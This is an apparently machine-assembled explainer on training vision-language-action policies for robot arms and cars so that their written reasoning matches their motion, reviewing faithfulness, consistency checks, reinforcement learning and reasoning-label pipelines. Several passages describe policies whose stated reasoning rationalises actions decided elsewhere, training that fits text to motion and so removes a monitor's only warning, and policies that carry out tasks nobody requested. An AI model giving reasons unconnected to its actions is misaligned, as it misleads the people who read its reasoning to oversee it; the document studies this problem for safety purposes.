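# Training vision-language-action policies so that their stated reasoning matches their actions

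## Robot policies that write their reasoning before they move

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs motion for a robot or vehicle. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from internet data to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots or cars at work. Before each motion, some VLA policies write a short text that describes the scene, gives a reason or lays out a plan. The motion may not match the text. For example, a driving policy may write that it will stop for a pedestrian and then produce a path that does not stop.

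Researchers have developed several ways to train a policy so that its text and motion agree. This would help people supervise the machine, since a sentence is much easier to read than a list of coordinates. But agreement can arise in two ways. The motion may depend on the text, in which case "I will stop for the pedestrian" is evidence of what the car will do and why. Or the policy may have learned to write text that matches the motion it would have produced anyway. The sentence then still predicts the motion, but the stated reason may have nothing to do with why the car moves that way.

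### What goes in and what comes out

The inputs vary with the machine. In driving, they can include images from six to eight cameras around the car, laser scans, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the car's speed and steering angle (Hu, Liu and colleagues' 2025 survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*). A robot arm typically works from one or more camera views, the position of its joints or gripper, and a task such as putting the soup in the basket. Together, these inputs are called the observation, written o.

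The output, written a, is usually a short stretch of motion rather than a single command. For an arm, it is an action chunk, a few consecutive changes in the gripper's position and orientation, plus opening or closing. For a car, it is usually a trajectory, a series of points the car should reach at set times, although some policies output steering, throttle and brake values directly. The driving policy in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in two seconds of history and predicts a trajectory of 64 waypoints, a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading.

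Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, had already helped language models with hard questions when Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to a robot arm in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They argued that a robot's written plan also had to connect with what the cameras showed. Their policy therefore restated the task, wrote a plan, picked the current sub-task, named a movement such as "move left", and gave the pixel positions of the gripper and of the objects on the table before producing the action. Its success rate on tasks with unfamiliar objects, scenes and instructions was 28 percentage points higher than that of OpenVLA, the policy on which it was built, with no additional robot demonstrations. By autumn 2026, reasoning text had become increasingly common in both driving (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026,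 *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*) and manipulation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *From Reasoning to Action*).

Writing out the reasoning slows the policy down. OpenVLA generates 7 tokens (the units in which a language model reads and writes) for each step of motion, and the policy of Zawalski and colleagues generates about 350. To avoid this delay, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, trained policies on reasoning text but had them skip it when the robot was running. These policies kept most of the improvement and ran about three times as fast. Learning to write the text had apparently improved the network's internal representation of the scene. A rise in task success after training on reasoning text is therefore weak evidence that the policy uses the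 text when it moves.

### Text first, then motion

With z for the reasoning text, the standard description of such a policy is

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) · p(a | z, o)

The policy first samples a text *z* given the observation, then samples a motion *a* given both the text and the observation. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) describe driving policies this way in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, and Zhang and colleagues use the same form for robot arms.

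This equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any text and any motion, even if neither influences the other. The second factor, p(a | z, o), contains o as well as z, so a trained policy can ignore the text and choose its motion from the cameras alone, in which case p(a | z, o) = p(a | o). Replacing "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear" would then leave the trajectory unchanged.

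A policy's stated reasoning can match its actions without influencing them. When a driving policy sees a pedestrian on a crossing, it is likely to write "stop" because annotators wrote it in similar scenes, and to brake because drivers braked in them. The two outputs match because the pedestrian prompts both. Some designs make this more likely. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving, describes architectures that compute the text and the trajectory from shared visual features without making the trajectory explicitly depend on the text. Text and motion that match in this way are called consistent. Faithfulness is a stronger property, which requires the text to reflect the process that produced the motion.

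A motion step that received only the text, with no direct route from the cameras, could not bypass the stated reasoning, but it would lack details it needs to plan a path. A sentence about a pedestrian does not determine 64 waypoints, because it leaves out the curve of the lane, the exact distance to the crossing and the width of the gap beside the parked van. Longer and more exact text would supply more of these details, but it would take time that a moving car can hardly spare.

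### Tokens or an action expert

How the text can reach the motion depends on how the policy produces motion, and there are two common ways.

One approach is to treat motion as more text. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement dimension into 256 bins and gives each bin its own token, so a single token can mean "move the gripper this far left." The network writes its reasoning and then continues with action tokens. Each new token can draw on all the earlier ones, including the reasoning. Training is simple because next-token prediction covers both reasoning and actions.

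The other way is an action expert, a separate part of the network that turns the language model's internal state into continuous motion. Many action experts use flow matching. In training, a developer blends a demonstrated motion a with random noise ε to get a_t = t·a + (1 − t)·ε, with t between 0 and 1. The expert learns to predict the direction a − ε, which leads from the noise to the motion. When the robot runs, the expert starts from fresh noise and takes a few small steps in the predicted direction until the noise becomes a usable trajectory. Different starting noise can give different trajectories for the same scene and text.

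Alpamayo-R1 trains its language model with 128 motion tokens per trajectory (an acceleration and a curvature for each of the 64 waypoints), but on the road it uses an action expert to produce the path because it is faster. On NVIDIA's hardware, the expert takes under 9 milliseconds, while writing out the tokens takes 222. The expert receives the language model's stored state for the reasoning text as well as for the images and the car's past motion.

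Manalu and colleagues compared four driving policies that differ in how they connect reasoning to action. AutoVLA writes both as tokens in one stream, and two versions of Alpamayo use an action expert. In ORION, a generative planner receives an internal planning signal from the language model instead of the text the model wrote. Readers can't tell this from ORION's output, which is a text followed by a trajectory, like that of the other policies.

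### How these policies learn

Training mostly runs in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce demonstrated text and motion. For a demonstrated text z* and motion a*, the loss is

−log p(z*, a* | o) = −log p(z* | o) − log p(a* | z*, o)

The first term falls as the demonstrated text becomes more probable, and the second falls as the demonstrated motion does. Neither term compares the policy's own text with its own motion. During training, the motion step receives the annotator's text, but on the road it receives the policy's text, including any mistakes. *Alpamayo-R1* lists contradictions between reasoning and action among the known limits of this stage.

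The second stage is reinforcement learning. The policy now produces its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Several of the methods for aligning text and motion use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It draws a group of outputs for the same input and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean:

A_i = r_i − r̄

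Suppose a policy produces four pairs of text and trajectory for one street scene, and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so the first two pairs have an advantage of +0.5 and the last two have −0.5, and training shifts probability from the last two to the first two. If all four had scored 1, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the scene. Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, but Zhang and colleagues leave this step out because it can amplify noise when the rewards are close together. *Alpamayo-R1* adds a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by SFT.

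The method works the same way whether the reward measures the quality of the text, the safety of the path, or how well the two match. A reward for matching gives the same score whether training changed the path to fit the text or the text to fit the path.

For the motion alone, the usual yardstick in driving is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted waypoints and those of the recorded human driver:

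ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖a_i − a_i*‖, summed over the T waypoints

A lower ADE is better, and a common variant lets the policy make six predictions and counts only the closest. On this variant, NVIDIA's smallest model was off by 0.994 metres over six seconds in difficult scenes after fine-tuning on trajectories only, and by 0.868 metres after fine-tuning on reasoning text as well. That is a real gain for the driving, but the formula doesn't include the text, so a policy can lower its ADE while writing nonsense.

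### When the two disagree

*Alpamayo-R1* shows two driving cases in which the model's trajectory did not match its written reasoning after SFT. In the first, the model wrote that the car should slow down and stop at a stop sign, then accelerate once the way was clear, but the trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed. In the second, it wrote that the car should follow the vehicle ahead and keep its lane, but the trajectory changed lanes.

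*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that was given the task of putting the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. The policy wrote a sensible plan, ending with the statement that it now needed to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the policy's written plans were always right, and most failures came from motion that did not carry out the plan. The paper's remedy, SEAL, samples several motions while the robot is running and executes the one whose predicted outcome best fits the text.

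In all three cases the text was better than the motion, but training should not always make the motion follow the text. The same policy can describe a scene incorrectly and still steer correctly, and forcing the motion to follow the text would then make the driving worse.

### A policy that always moves

An ordinary VLA policy cannot decline a request as a chatbot can, because its training pairs every input with a demonstrated motion. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, add that some data pipelines even delete the moments in which the robot stood still. They gave six policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every episode, and five went on to complete an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. Opening the prompt with an explicit order to stay still unless there was a task did not stop any of them.

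If only the outcome is measured, a policy that tried to follow an instruction and failed can look like one that refused. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight policies on instructions with a false premise, such as a request to move an object that was not there. Completion rates dropped, but the arms often kept heading for the original target along much the same path and failed only later.

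Developers can train a policy to stop safely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, paired demonstrations of forbidden tasks with commands to hold still. When their policy took over partway through such a task, it completed the task in 1.3% of cases, against 99.7% for the original policy. However, the developers had to choose the forbidden tasks in advance, and the method suits only tasks in which holding still is safe. Hou and colleagues also mention a policy trained to correct a false premise before acting. Standard training includes neither method, and a policy trained without them responds to any input by moving.

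When a policy must always output a motion, only its reasoning text can warn in words that something is in the way or that the instruction makes no sense. A car's trajectory may show caution through braking, but braking does not distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow that the network mistook for one, and by the time a passenger feels it the car is already acting. Manalu and colleagues point out that anyone who reads "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" relies on two separate conditions. The stated reason has to contribute to the manoeuvre, and the pedestrian has to be a cause of the slowing down.

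## What should agree with what

Before choosing a loss or a reward, a developer has to decide what the reasoning text should agree with. It could match the robot's motion, the scene in front of the cameras, or the computation inside the network that produced the motion. The developer may also want the text only to improve the robot's task performance. In practice, a method can achieve one of these aims without advancing the others.

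### Four properties

Foutter and colleagues contrast faithful reasoning with functional reasoning, which improves the policy's performance. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) built a policy whose reasoning is functional but cannot be faithful. They trained three versions of one network on each of four benchmarks, covering robot arms and driving. The first learned no reasoning text. The second learned to write reasoning text, which its action expert read before acting. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same text, but its action expert could not read what it wrote for the current step. TacitVLA performed as well as the second version, and its success rate was up to 17.1% higher than the first version's. On tasks that need memory, part of the gain may come from a running list of finished subtasks, which only the reasoning versions kept. On the other tasks, TacitVLA writes no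 text when it runs, so there is no stated reasoning to compare with its actions.

Reasoning can also be consistent with an action without being true or affecting the decision. Suppose a car's policy outputs "the road is clear, so I will keep my speed" while a cyclist moves into its lane, and the car keeps its speed because it was travelling at that speed a second earlier. The text matches the motion, but it is false and had no part in the decision. Real policies can also be consistent without being faithful. AutoVLA, a policy tested by Manalu and colleagues, moved to the side it had named in 187 of 202 scenes, although changing the content of its reasoning altered its path only a little. Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean the match between a plan and its outcome, so the gains they report are gains in consistency.

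Text is grounded if it accurately describes what the cameras show. When Foutter and colleagues edited a street image to put a cyclist in the roadway, two policies described the hazard correctly but did not act on it. One, trained only to reduce trajectory error, generated text saying it should slow down, and then sped up. The other, Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's driving model, generated text saying it would yield, and then steered without slowing.

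Text that faithfully reports why a policy acted can still be wrong about the scene. If a network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes "pedestrian ahead, brake" and brakes because of those words, it has given its real reason for an unnecessary stop. How much an error in the text affects the output can vary by task, even within one model. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the numbers in GPT-3.5's written reasoning with random digits. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8% on school word problems, but only from 78.2% to 76.4% on the addition of long numbers, where supplying correct working did not help either. The model relied on its text for the word problems but not for the addition. A driving policy could likewise use its reasoning at a busy junction and ignore it on a straight road.

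### A chain from the camera to the trajectory

Foutter and colleagues give these ideas a formal shape. Their driving policy writes three things between the observation o and the trajectory a. It describes the scene (z₁), justifies a move (z₂) and names a meta-action (z₃), which consists of a label for speed, such as "yield", and a label for steering, such as "lane keeping":

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

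In a perfectly faithful policy, each step would depend only on the step before it:

p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Because o appears only in the first factor, whatever the cameras show can reach the trajectory only through the text.

To define faithfulness in terms of causes, Foutter and colleagues ask what happens when someone overwrites a step. In causal inference, do(z_k = z_k′) means setting step k to a new value by hand. A policy is mechanistically faithful if, for every step and every replacement,

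p(a | do(z_k = z_k′), o, z_<k) = E[p(a | z₃)]

where z_<k stands for the steps before k, and the average on the right is over the later steps that the policy generates from z_k′. (If the overwritten step is the meta-action itself, the right side is simply the motion that follows from the new label.) The left side is the motion the policy produces in this particular scene after the edit. The right side contains no o, so the motion has to follow from the new text whatever the cameras show. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera images must not be able to pull it back into its lane.

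No practical driving policy could fully meet this standard, because it needs camera images as well as the text to plan an exact path. A workable version would require the text to determine the decision, such as whether to stop, and let the policy use the images for the geometry.

Foutter and colleagues check ordinary outputs because overwriting steps throughout training would be impractical. They compare five pairs. The failures in this table are invented examples.

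| Pair | What should hold | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and scene description (o, z₁) | The description is true of the image | "The crossing is empty", with a pedestrian on it |
| Scene description and justification (z₁, z₂) | The reason follows from the description | The description has a green light, and the reason is a red one |
| Justification and meta-action (z₂, z₃) | The label fits the reason | "Let the cyclist go first", labelled "pass" |
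| Meta-action and trajectory (z₃, a) | The path carries out the label | "Turn right", followed by a straight path |
| Justification and trajectory (z₂, a) | The path does what the reason promised | "Come to a halt", followed by a path that only slows |

The last pair compares the stated reasoning directly with the path, because the label between them can hide a mismatch. The label "yield" covers both slowing and stopping, so a path that only slows can fit the label even when the stated plan was to stop.

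For each pair, R(u, v) is 1 if the two parts agree in meaning and 0 otherwise. The trace consistency F is the product of the five values, so it is 1 only if every pair agrees.

How strict the check is depends on the judge. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio on examples labeled by Google's Gemini. For the second pair, they told Gemini to compare the justification with the image and ignore the scene description, so a justification could contradict the policy's own description and still pass. They also told Gemini to pass justifications that make no specific claim about the motion. "Proceed with care" fits almost any trajectory, so a policy could score better by making fewer specific claims.

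### Necessary but not sufficient

Foutter and colleagues prove that if the judge is never wrong and the policy is mechanistically faithful, every output has F = 1. In a faithful policy, each step comes only from the one before it, so a perfect judge will find that neighbouring steps agree. The justification and the trajectory are not neighbours, but the justification can affect the trajectory only through the meta-action. The decision that the trajectory carries out must therefore come from the justification by way of the meta-action, so these two agree as well. All five pairs pass, which makes their product, F, equal to 1.

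This argument requires each step to match the meaning of the step before it, as well as being caused by it. Foutter and colleagues seem to intend this when they require "turn right" to produce a right turn. A policy that has learned to turn left whenever it writes "turn right" satisfies the equation, because overwriting the label always changes the path and the camera images have no separate effect, yet it fails the fourth check. Similarly, when a policy brakes for a shadow, the image caused the description, but the description is false. Without the assumption about meaning, a failed check could mean either that the policy bypassed its text or that it used the text and made a mistake.

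Even if a perfect judge finds that a policy's text always matches its actions, the text may not influence those actions. For example, two cars might encounter only a pedestrian on a crossing or an empty road. Both write "brake" and brake for the pedestrian, and both write "go" and drive on when the road is empty. Car A chooses its motion by reading its text, while Car B uses the cameras and ignores the text. Their logs are identical, so both pass every check, and ordinary driving can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the text to "go" while a pedestrian is on the crossing, which would make Car A drive on while Car B still braked.

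Most people would rather be in front of Car B at that moment. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes a similar point about a language model that already knows an answer and is then given flawed reasoning. Giving the right answer anyway is perhaps the better behaviour, but it is unfaithful to the reasoning. Making a policy more faithful means that errors in its stated reasoning affect the driving more, so a developer who wants faithfulness also has to make that reasoning correct.

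### How text that comes first can be fitted to the motion

Stated reasoning can be a rationalization of a motion even when the text is generated before the motion. The network computes both from the same observation, and it may have determined much of the motion before it generates any text.

Some policies are trained on text that explains a motion already known when the text was written. Foutter and colleagues showed Gemini the path that the car went on to take and asked it to justify that path without mentioning it. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the human driver's future trajectory and asked it to explain the logic behind it. A policy that learns to write such text from camera images learns to predict the motion that usually follows and to explain it in advance. If it has learned to drive from the same recordings, it is also likely to produce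 that motion.

The policy also doesn't have to use its own explanation. Lu and colleagues point out that a policy generates its text from inputs the action expert already receives, so processing the text adds computation but no information. When the action expert can get everything it needs from the observation, ordinary training does little to make it depend on the text.

When a language model's reasoning and answer each come directly from the question, Bao and colleagues call the question a common cause. They describe such a model as explaining its answer instead of reasoning its way to it. In a causal chain, by contrast, the question leads to the reasoning, which leads to the answer.

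Cox and colleagues tested whether language models settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. They gave five models yes-or-no tasks and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the final answer from a model's internal state just before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.99 when the models judged whether a social interaction was acceptable, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most. Braking for a pedestrian in plain view may be more like the social task, and working out who goes next at a crowded junction more like logical deduction.

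The researchers then steered the models' internal states towards the opposite answer while the models were writing. The answer often flipped, and the text changed to match it. One model, steered towards calling a sentence about sport plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other responses gave true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. In a driving policy, an invented premise could agree with the motion, and only a comparison with the image would expose it. A true premise with an unsupported conclusion would fail later checks in the chain.

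Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report a similar result for models deciding whether to call a software tool. The researchers could sometimes read the decision before the model had produced any reasoning. Steering changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning text often justified the new choice.

Reading an answer early does not prove that the model has committed to it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe placed just before a model mentions a possible answer may be detecting the word it is about to write. Even if a model has formed an answer without relying on its written reasoning, misleading reasoning from someone else can change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of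 model and task. Yet on one task, spotting anachronisms, misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers.

These experiments used language models, but Song and colleagues found signs of the same thing in driving. They trained models on about 50,000 scenes. One model learned no reasoning and received no images, only a written account of the car's current state, recent movement and route. Its planning scores matched or exceeded those of the full model. Adding GRPO, with rewards for accurate planning and for writing the reasoning in the right format, did not substantially change this result. They concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of training and did not cause the plan. Manalu and colleagues object that this compares separately trained models. The comparison shows that a model can score well without reasoning text, but a model that does write the text may still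 use it.

### Moving the motion or moving the text

When text and motion disagree, training can change either one to make them match. Zhang and colleagues change the motion by freezing the network that generates the text and training only the starting noise from which the action expert builds its movement. This prevents training from changing the text to match the motion.

Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, work in the other direction. They start with a demonstrated action a and have a model propose several pieces of reasoning that could explain it. Each proposal z receives the weight

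w(z) = p(z, a | o) / q(z | o, a)

The numerator of each proposal's weight is the probability that the policy, without knowing the action, would write the reasoning z and then choose the action a. The denominator is the probability that the model proposes z when it already knows a. The method picks one proposal at random, with a higher chance for those with higher weights, and trains a new policy on the chosen texts. This favours reasoning that helps to predict the action. Compared with policies that always used every type of reasoning, the new policies succeeded 28% more often in manipulation and scored 21% lower on a measure of collisions in driving.

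The text here matches an expert's action, which is usually good, and the new policy may learn to use that text. Matching the text to the policy's own motion is riskier, because the text would also match the policy's mistakes.

In a hypothetical test of 100 scenes, each with a real hazard, the policy writes "brake" in 90. It brakes in 60 of those 90 and in none of the other 10. Text and motion agree in 70 scenes, the 60 where it does both and the 10 where it does neither. The other 30 are mismatches that a monitor could flag. Training can raise agreement to 100% in two ways.

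| | Before training | Motion moved to fit the text | Text moved to fit the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text says "brake" | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Policy brakes | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Agreement | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Hazards without braking | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged by a mismatch | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the motion to match the text prevents 30 failures to brake, while changing the text to match the motion prevents none and removes the monitor's only warning. If training resolves m of the 30 mismatches by changing the motion and the rest by changing the text, the car brakes in 60 + m scenes, and agreement is 100% whatever m is. A developer who watches only the agreement rate cannot tell these results apart. Counting how often "brake" appears in the text would help, since a fall from 90 to 60 on the same scenes would show that the text had changed.

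Even if the car brakes 90 times, that does not show that the text causes the braking. Training may have taught the car to recognise the other 30 hazards directly from its cameras, as Car B does. The car is safer either way, but only overwriting the text would show whether "I will brake for the pedestrian" is part of the reason it brakes.

In the example, it makes sense to change the motion to match the text because every hazard the text names is real. If the text names a hazard that isn't there, the motion should stay as it is. The developer can't tell which is wrong from the text and motion alone, and needs another source, such as labels for the objects in the image or a recording of what a human driver did.

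## Preparing paired reasoning and motion data

A recording of a human driver contains the camera images and the path of the car, but not the driver's reasons. Supervised fine-tuning needs all three, so people or models have to add the reasons afterwards. The policy learns to imitate these labels, so the way they are produced limits what its own statements can mean.

### NVIDIA's Chain of Causation labels

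*Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier driving datasets for labels that contain general advice to be cautious without a specific manoeuvre, give sunny weather as a cause, or refer to events that have not happened yet. The last fault is especially harmful because it teaches a policy to cite events its cameras have not shown. For example, a label two seconds into a clip might give a child as the reason for braking, although the child does not run into the road until four seconds in. NVIDIA built its Chain of Causation dataset, which covers 700,000 video segments, to avoid these faults.

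The first step is to choose clips by using simple rules to search 20-second recordings for identifiable decisions. Some decisions are reactions, such as stopping for a red light or giving a parked car more room, and others are preparations, such as looking for a gap before changing lanes. Uneventful driving is excluded because it offers little to explain.

The next step is to find the keyframe, the moment just before the decision takes effect. For a reaction, this is usually half a second before the car's behaviour changes. At a traffic light, it is the later of that moment and the frame in which the light changes, so that the images show the new colour. For preparations, the labellers mark a range of frames.

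Human annotators then work in two stages, first looking at the two seconds before the keyframe and listing anything that could affect the driver's decision, such as a pedestrian near a crossing or a narrowing lane. In the second stage, they look at the six seconds after the keyframe, discard clips with illegal or unsafe driving, and choose the driver's first decision from a fixed list. The list has seven decisions about speed, such as yielding or following the vehicle ahead, and eight about steering, such as changing lanes. An annotator picks at most one of each and writes a short text linking them to causes from the first stage. In one finished label, the car is waiting at an all-way stop while a black SUV crosses from the left and a white car from the right.

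A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors re-examine 10% to 20% of them. The checklist requires each label to give the immediate cause of the driver's decision. For example, a driver who stops behind a stationary car has stopped for that car, even if a red light further on is holding up the queue. If nothing before the keyframe explains the decision, the annotator marks the cause as unobserved.

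People produce about a tenth of the labels. For the rest, software picks keyframes where the meta-action changes, and a model such as GPT-5 writes the text.

To check the labels, the team had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The questions covered the driving decision, the presence of causes, and whether those causes explained the decision. GPT-5 agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time. This figure measures GPT-5's reliability as a grader rather than the quality of the labels, and raw agreement can overstate that reliability. If 90% of the labels were good, a grader that passed everything would agree with people 90% of the time.

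With this grader, the structured labels scored about 2.3 times as high as free-form text on causal relationships (132.8% higher). If the score is the share of labels that pass, the free-form text must have passed less than 43% of the time, since no score can exceed 100%. But neither GPT-5 nor the human evaluators knew what the drivers had been thinking, so a high score means only that the stated cause is a good reason for the decision, and the driver may have had a different one.

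### Reasons written after the fact

The Chain of Causation procedure excludes future events from the list of causes, but those events still affect which causes reach the final text. GPT-5 receives all eight seconds of video, along with the car's trajectory and meta-actions. The prompt instructs it to look for causes in the first two seconds and use the other six to work out what the driver did. After identifying the driver's decision, it ranks the causes and keeps those it identifies as having influenced that decision.

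The order is even clearer in Foutter and colleagues' prompt, which asks Gemini to justify a path it has already seen. Gemini receives a camera image with the next six seconds of driving drawn on it as a red line, a plot of the same path from above, and a chart of the car's speed. It describes the scene, uses the plots to classify the speed and steering decisions, and only then writes the justification. Gemini also writes two shorter justifications that, unlike the main one, may mention the line, the plot and the chart. The researchers leave these out of the policy's training data, so the policy isn't trained on sentences that would reveal how Gemini reached its explanation. The prompt also doesn't let Gemini answer that it can see no reason, an option NVIDIA's annotators have.

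Suppose a driver slows down to read a house number while a pedestrian walks along the pavement. A labeller who knows that the car slowed will look for a cause and find the pedestrian. The resulting label would give the wrong reason for the driver's action, but it would pass all five of Foutter and colleagues' consistency checks, because the pedestrian is there, slowing for a pedestrian is sensible, and the car's path shows it slowing.

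*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) tested how showing the model the recorded trajectory affects its explanations. Human scorers found that explanations written with the trajectory were less faithful to the causes in the scene than those written without it, and contained severe hallucinations much more often. In direct comparisons, the scorers also preferred the explanations written with the trajectory less often.

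Hiding the trajectory also creates a problem, because many scenes allow more than one sensible motion. A labeller who sees only a slow cyclist ahead may explain why the car should wait when the recorded driver overtook. Training on that pair would teach the policy to give reasoning that contradicts its actions. The same paper's solution is to have the model infer a plan from the scene first, and to use the trajectory only afterwards as a target for checking that plan.

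Instructions have a similar timing problem. Most driving datasets add them after the drive, but a passenger or navigation app gives them before the turn. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) provides both kinds of instruction for the same recorded drives, so researchers can compare them while the scene and path stay the same.

### Keeping the text that predicts the action

R&B-EnCoRe, the method of Ganai and colleagues, accepts explanations written in hindsight and then filters them. It starts with several types of text for each demonstration, such as a plan, a list of visible objects, the current subtask and the next movement, and drops some types at random. The researchers train one model on these mixtures to do two jobs. In about half the examples it writes the text and then the action, as a robot would have to. In the rest it receives the action and writes text to explain it. The trained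 model supplies both the proposed explanations and the probabilities in the selection weight from the previous section, which can be split up:

w(z) = p(z | o) · p(a | z, o) / q(z | o, a)

The first factor is low when the model would have been unlikely to write the explanation before knowing the action. The second is high when the explanation makes the action easier to predict.

The driver who slowed down to read a house number can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. If the three terms are 0.10, 0.6 and 0.15 for "slow down for the pedestrian", that reason gets a weight of 0.4. If they are 0.01, 0.8 and 0.2 for "slow down to read the house number", it gets 0.04. The method is then ten times as likely to keep the pedestrian reason, although the house number was the real one. It tends to keep reasons that a policy could have found from the cameras. That makes sense for control,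 since a policy can't act on what it can't see, but it does not recover why the driver slowed.

On simulated manipulation tasks, the policy trained on filtered text succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the policy trained on every type of text. The filtered text was half as long. The difference was larger on a real arm, where the policy trained on filtered text succeeded in 94 of 117 trials, compared with 74 for the policy trained on every type and 62 for a policy trained without reasoning. To save time, the researchers had these policies produce actions without writing any text during the trials.

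The filter is also fairly coarse. In driving, choosing types of text at random achieved more than a third of the filter's reduction in the collision measure. When the researchers added subjective remarks about the weather to the training text for legged robots, the filter removed these remarks more often than any other type of text, but about 37% of the texts still contained them afterward.

### Labels that help control

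For robot arms, R&B-EnCoRe mostly kept short descriptions of the next movement, the gripper's position and the current subtask. It kept explanations of a movement less often than the movement's name, and kept lists of visible objects in only about 20% of the texts.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tested the types of reasoning separately. Its base model succeeded in 19.0% of a set of difficult simulated tasks without reasoning text. Training it to write only a goal, a plan, a subtask or a rationale lowered the success rate by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. Training it to describe the arm's next movement raised the rate by 4.1 points, and training it to mark the coming path as points in the image raised it by 4.8. The richest combination tested added 8.2 points, so the higher-level text seems to help once something ties it to the motion. Zawalski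 and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, when text about objects and the gripper's position worked much better than plans alone.

Adding more labels can also hurt performance. Automatic tools produce object boxes and gripper positions that shift between nearly identical images, so the model has to learn different answers for the same scene. In one experiment with pretraining, adding only gripper positions lowered performance by 5.6 points, and adding only object boxes lowered it by 6.1. The remedies in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought* include better annotation, labelling the unstable items less often, and leaving the reasoning out of some training examples. The final model does not generate reasoning text when it runs the robot.

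These results are a problem for anyone who wants the text to explain the robot's actions, because the most useful labels for an arm describe what it is about to do, such as "move left", without giving a reason. A developer who chose labels by task success alone could end up with a policy whose text matches its motion very well but doesn't explain it.

Results for driving seem to differ somewhat from those for robot arms. In difficult scenes, training NVIDIA's model on labels that named only the meta-actions reduced trajectory error just over half as much as training it on the full Chain of Causation labels, so the causal text accounted for the rest of the improvement. The difference may be because an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" already specifies what an arm should do, while a car's next move depends on what other road users are doing.

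### Text from the planner that chose the motion

A conventional planning program records its calculations, so a label describing its reasoning can be checked directly, unlike a label for a human driver. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such records as training text in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*. They ran three rule-based planners in simulation. One keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, another adds rules for changing lanes, and the third generates candidate paths, rejects unsafe ones and scores the rest. They saved each planner's internal state without altering its calculations, then turned it into text with four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the options considered and the decision.

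In one example, a car is travelling at 4.3 metres per second towards a red light. At each half-second step, the planner compares the distance to the light with the distance the car needs to stop safely. The table below shows the first four steps. Its last column comes from the path in the same training example.

| Time | Distance to light | Distance needed | Braking | Speed after step | Distance covered in next half-second |
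|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 11.6 m | 12.9 m | 0.28 m/s² | 4.2 m/s | 2.10 m |
| 1.0 s | 9.4 m | 12.4 m | 0.75 m/s² | 3.8 m/s | 1.91 m |
| 1.5 s | 7.3 m | 11.0 m | 1.25 m/s² | 3.2 m/s | 1.60 m |
| 2.0 s | 5.4 m | 8.8 m | 1.61 m/s² | 2.4 m/s | 1.20 m |

The planner brakes because of the red light, which appears in the calculation that sets the braking. The text also gives an unusual amount of information about the motion. Multiplying each speed by half a second gives the next distance almost exactly, so a policy that wrote these numbers could work out most of its path from them. If it wrote only "Slow down for the pedestrian", it would have to rely far more on the camera images.

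Gao and colleagues trained a vision-language model on about 77,500 examples from 520 scenarios, using the planner that drove best in each kind of scenario. With three cameras, the mean error over three seconds fell from 0.47 metres without reasoning to 0.28 with concise reasoning text and 0.26 with detailed text. The share of paths that missed by more than a set threshold fell from 8.3% to 6.9% and 6.4% respectively. The concise record of the decisions gave most of the benefit, although the detailed one was two to three times as long.

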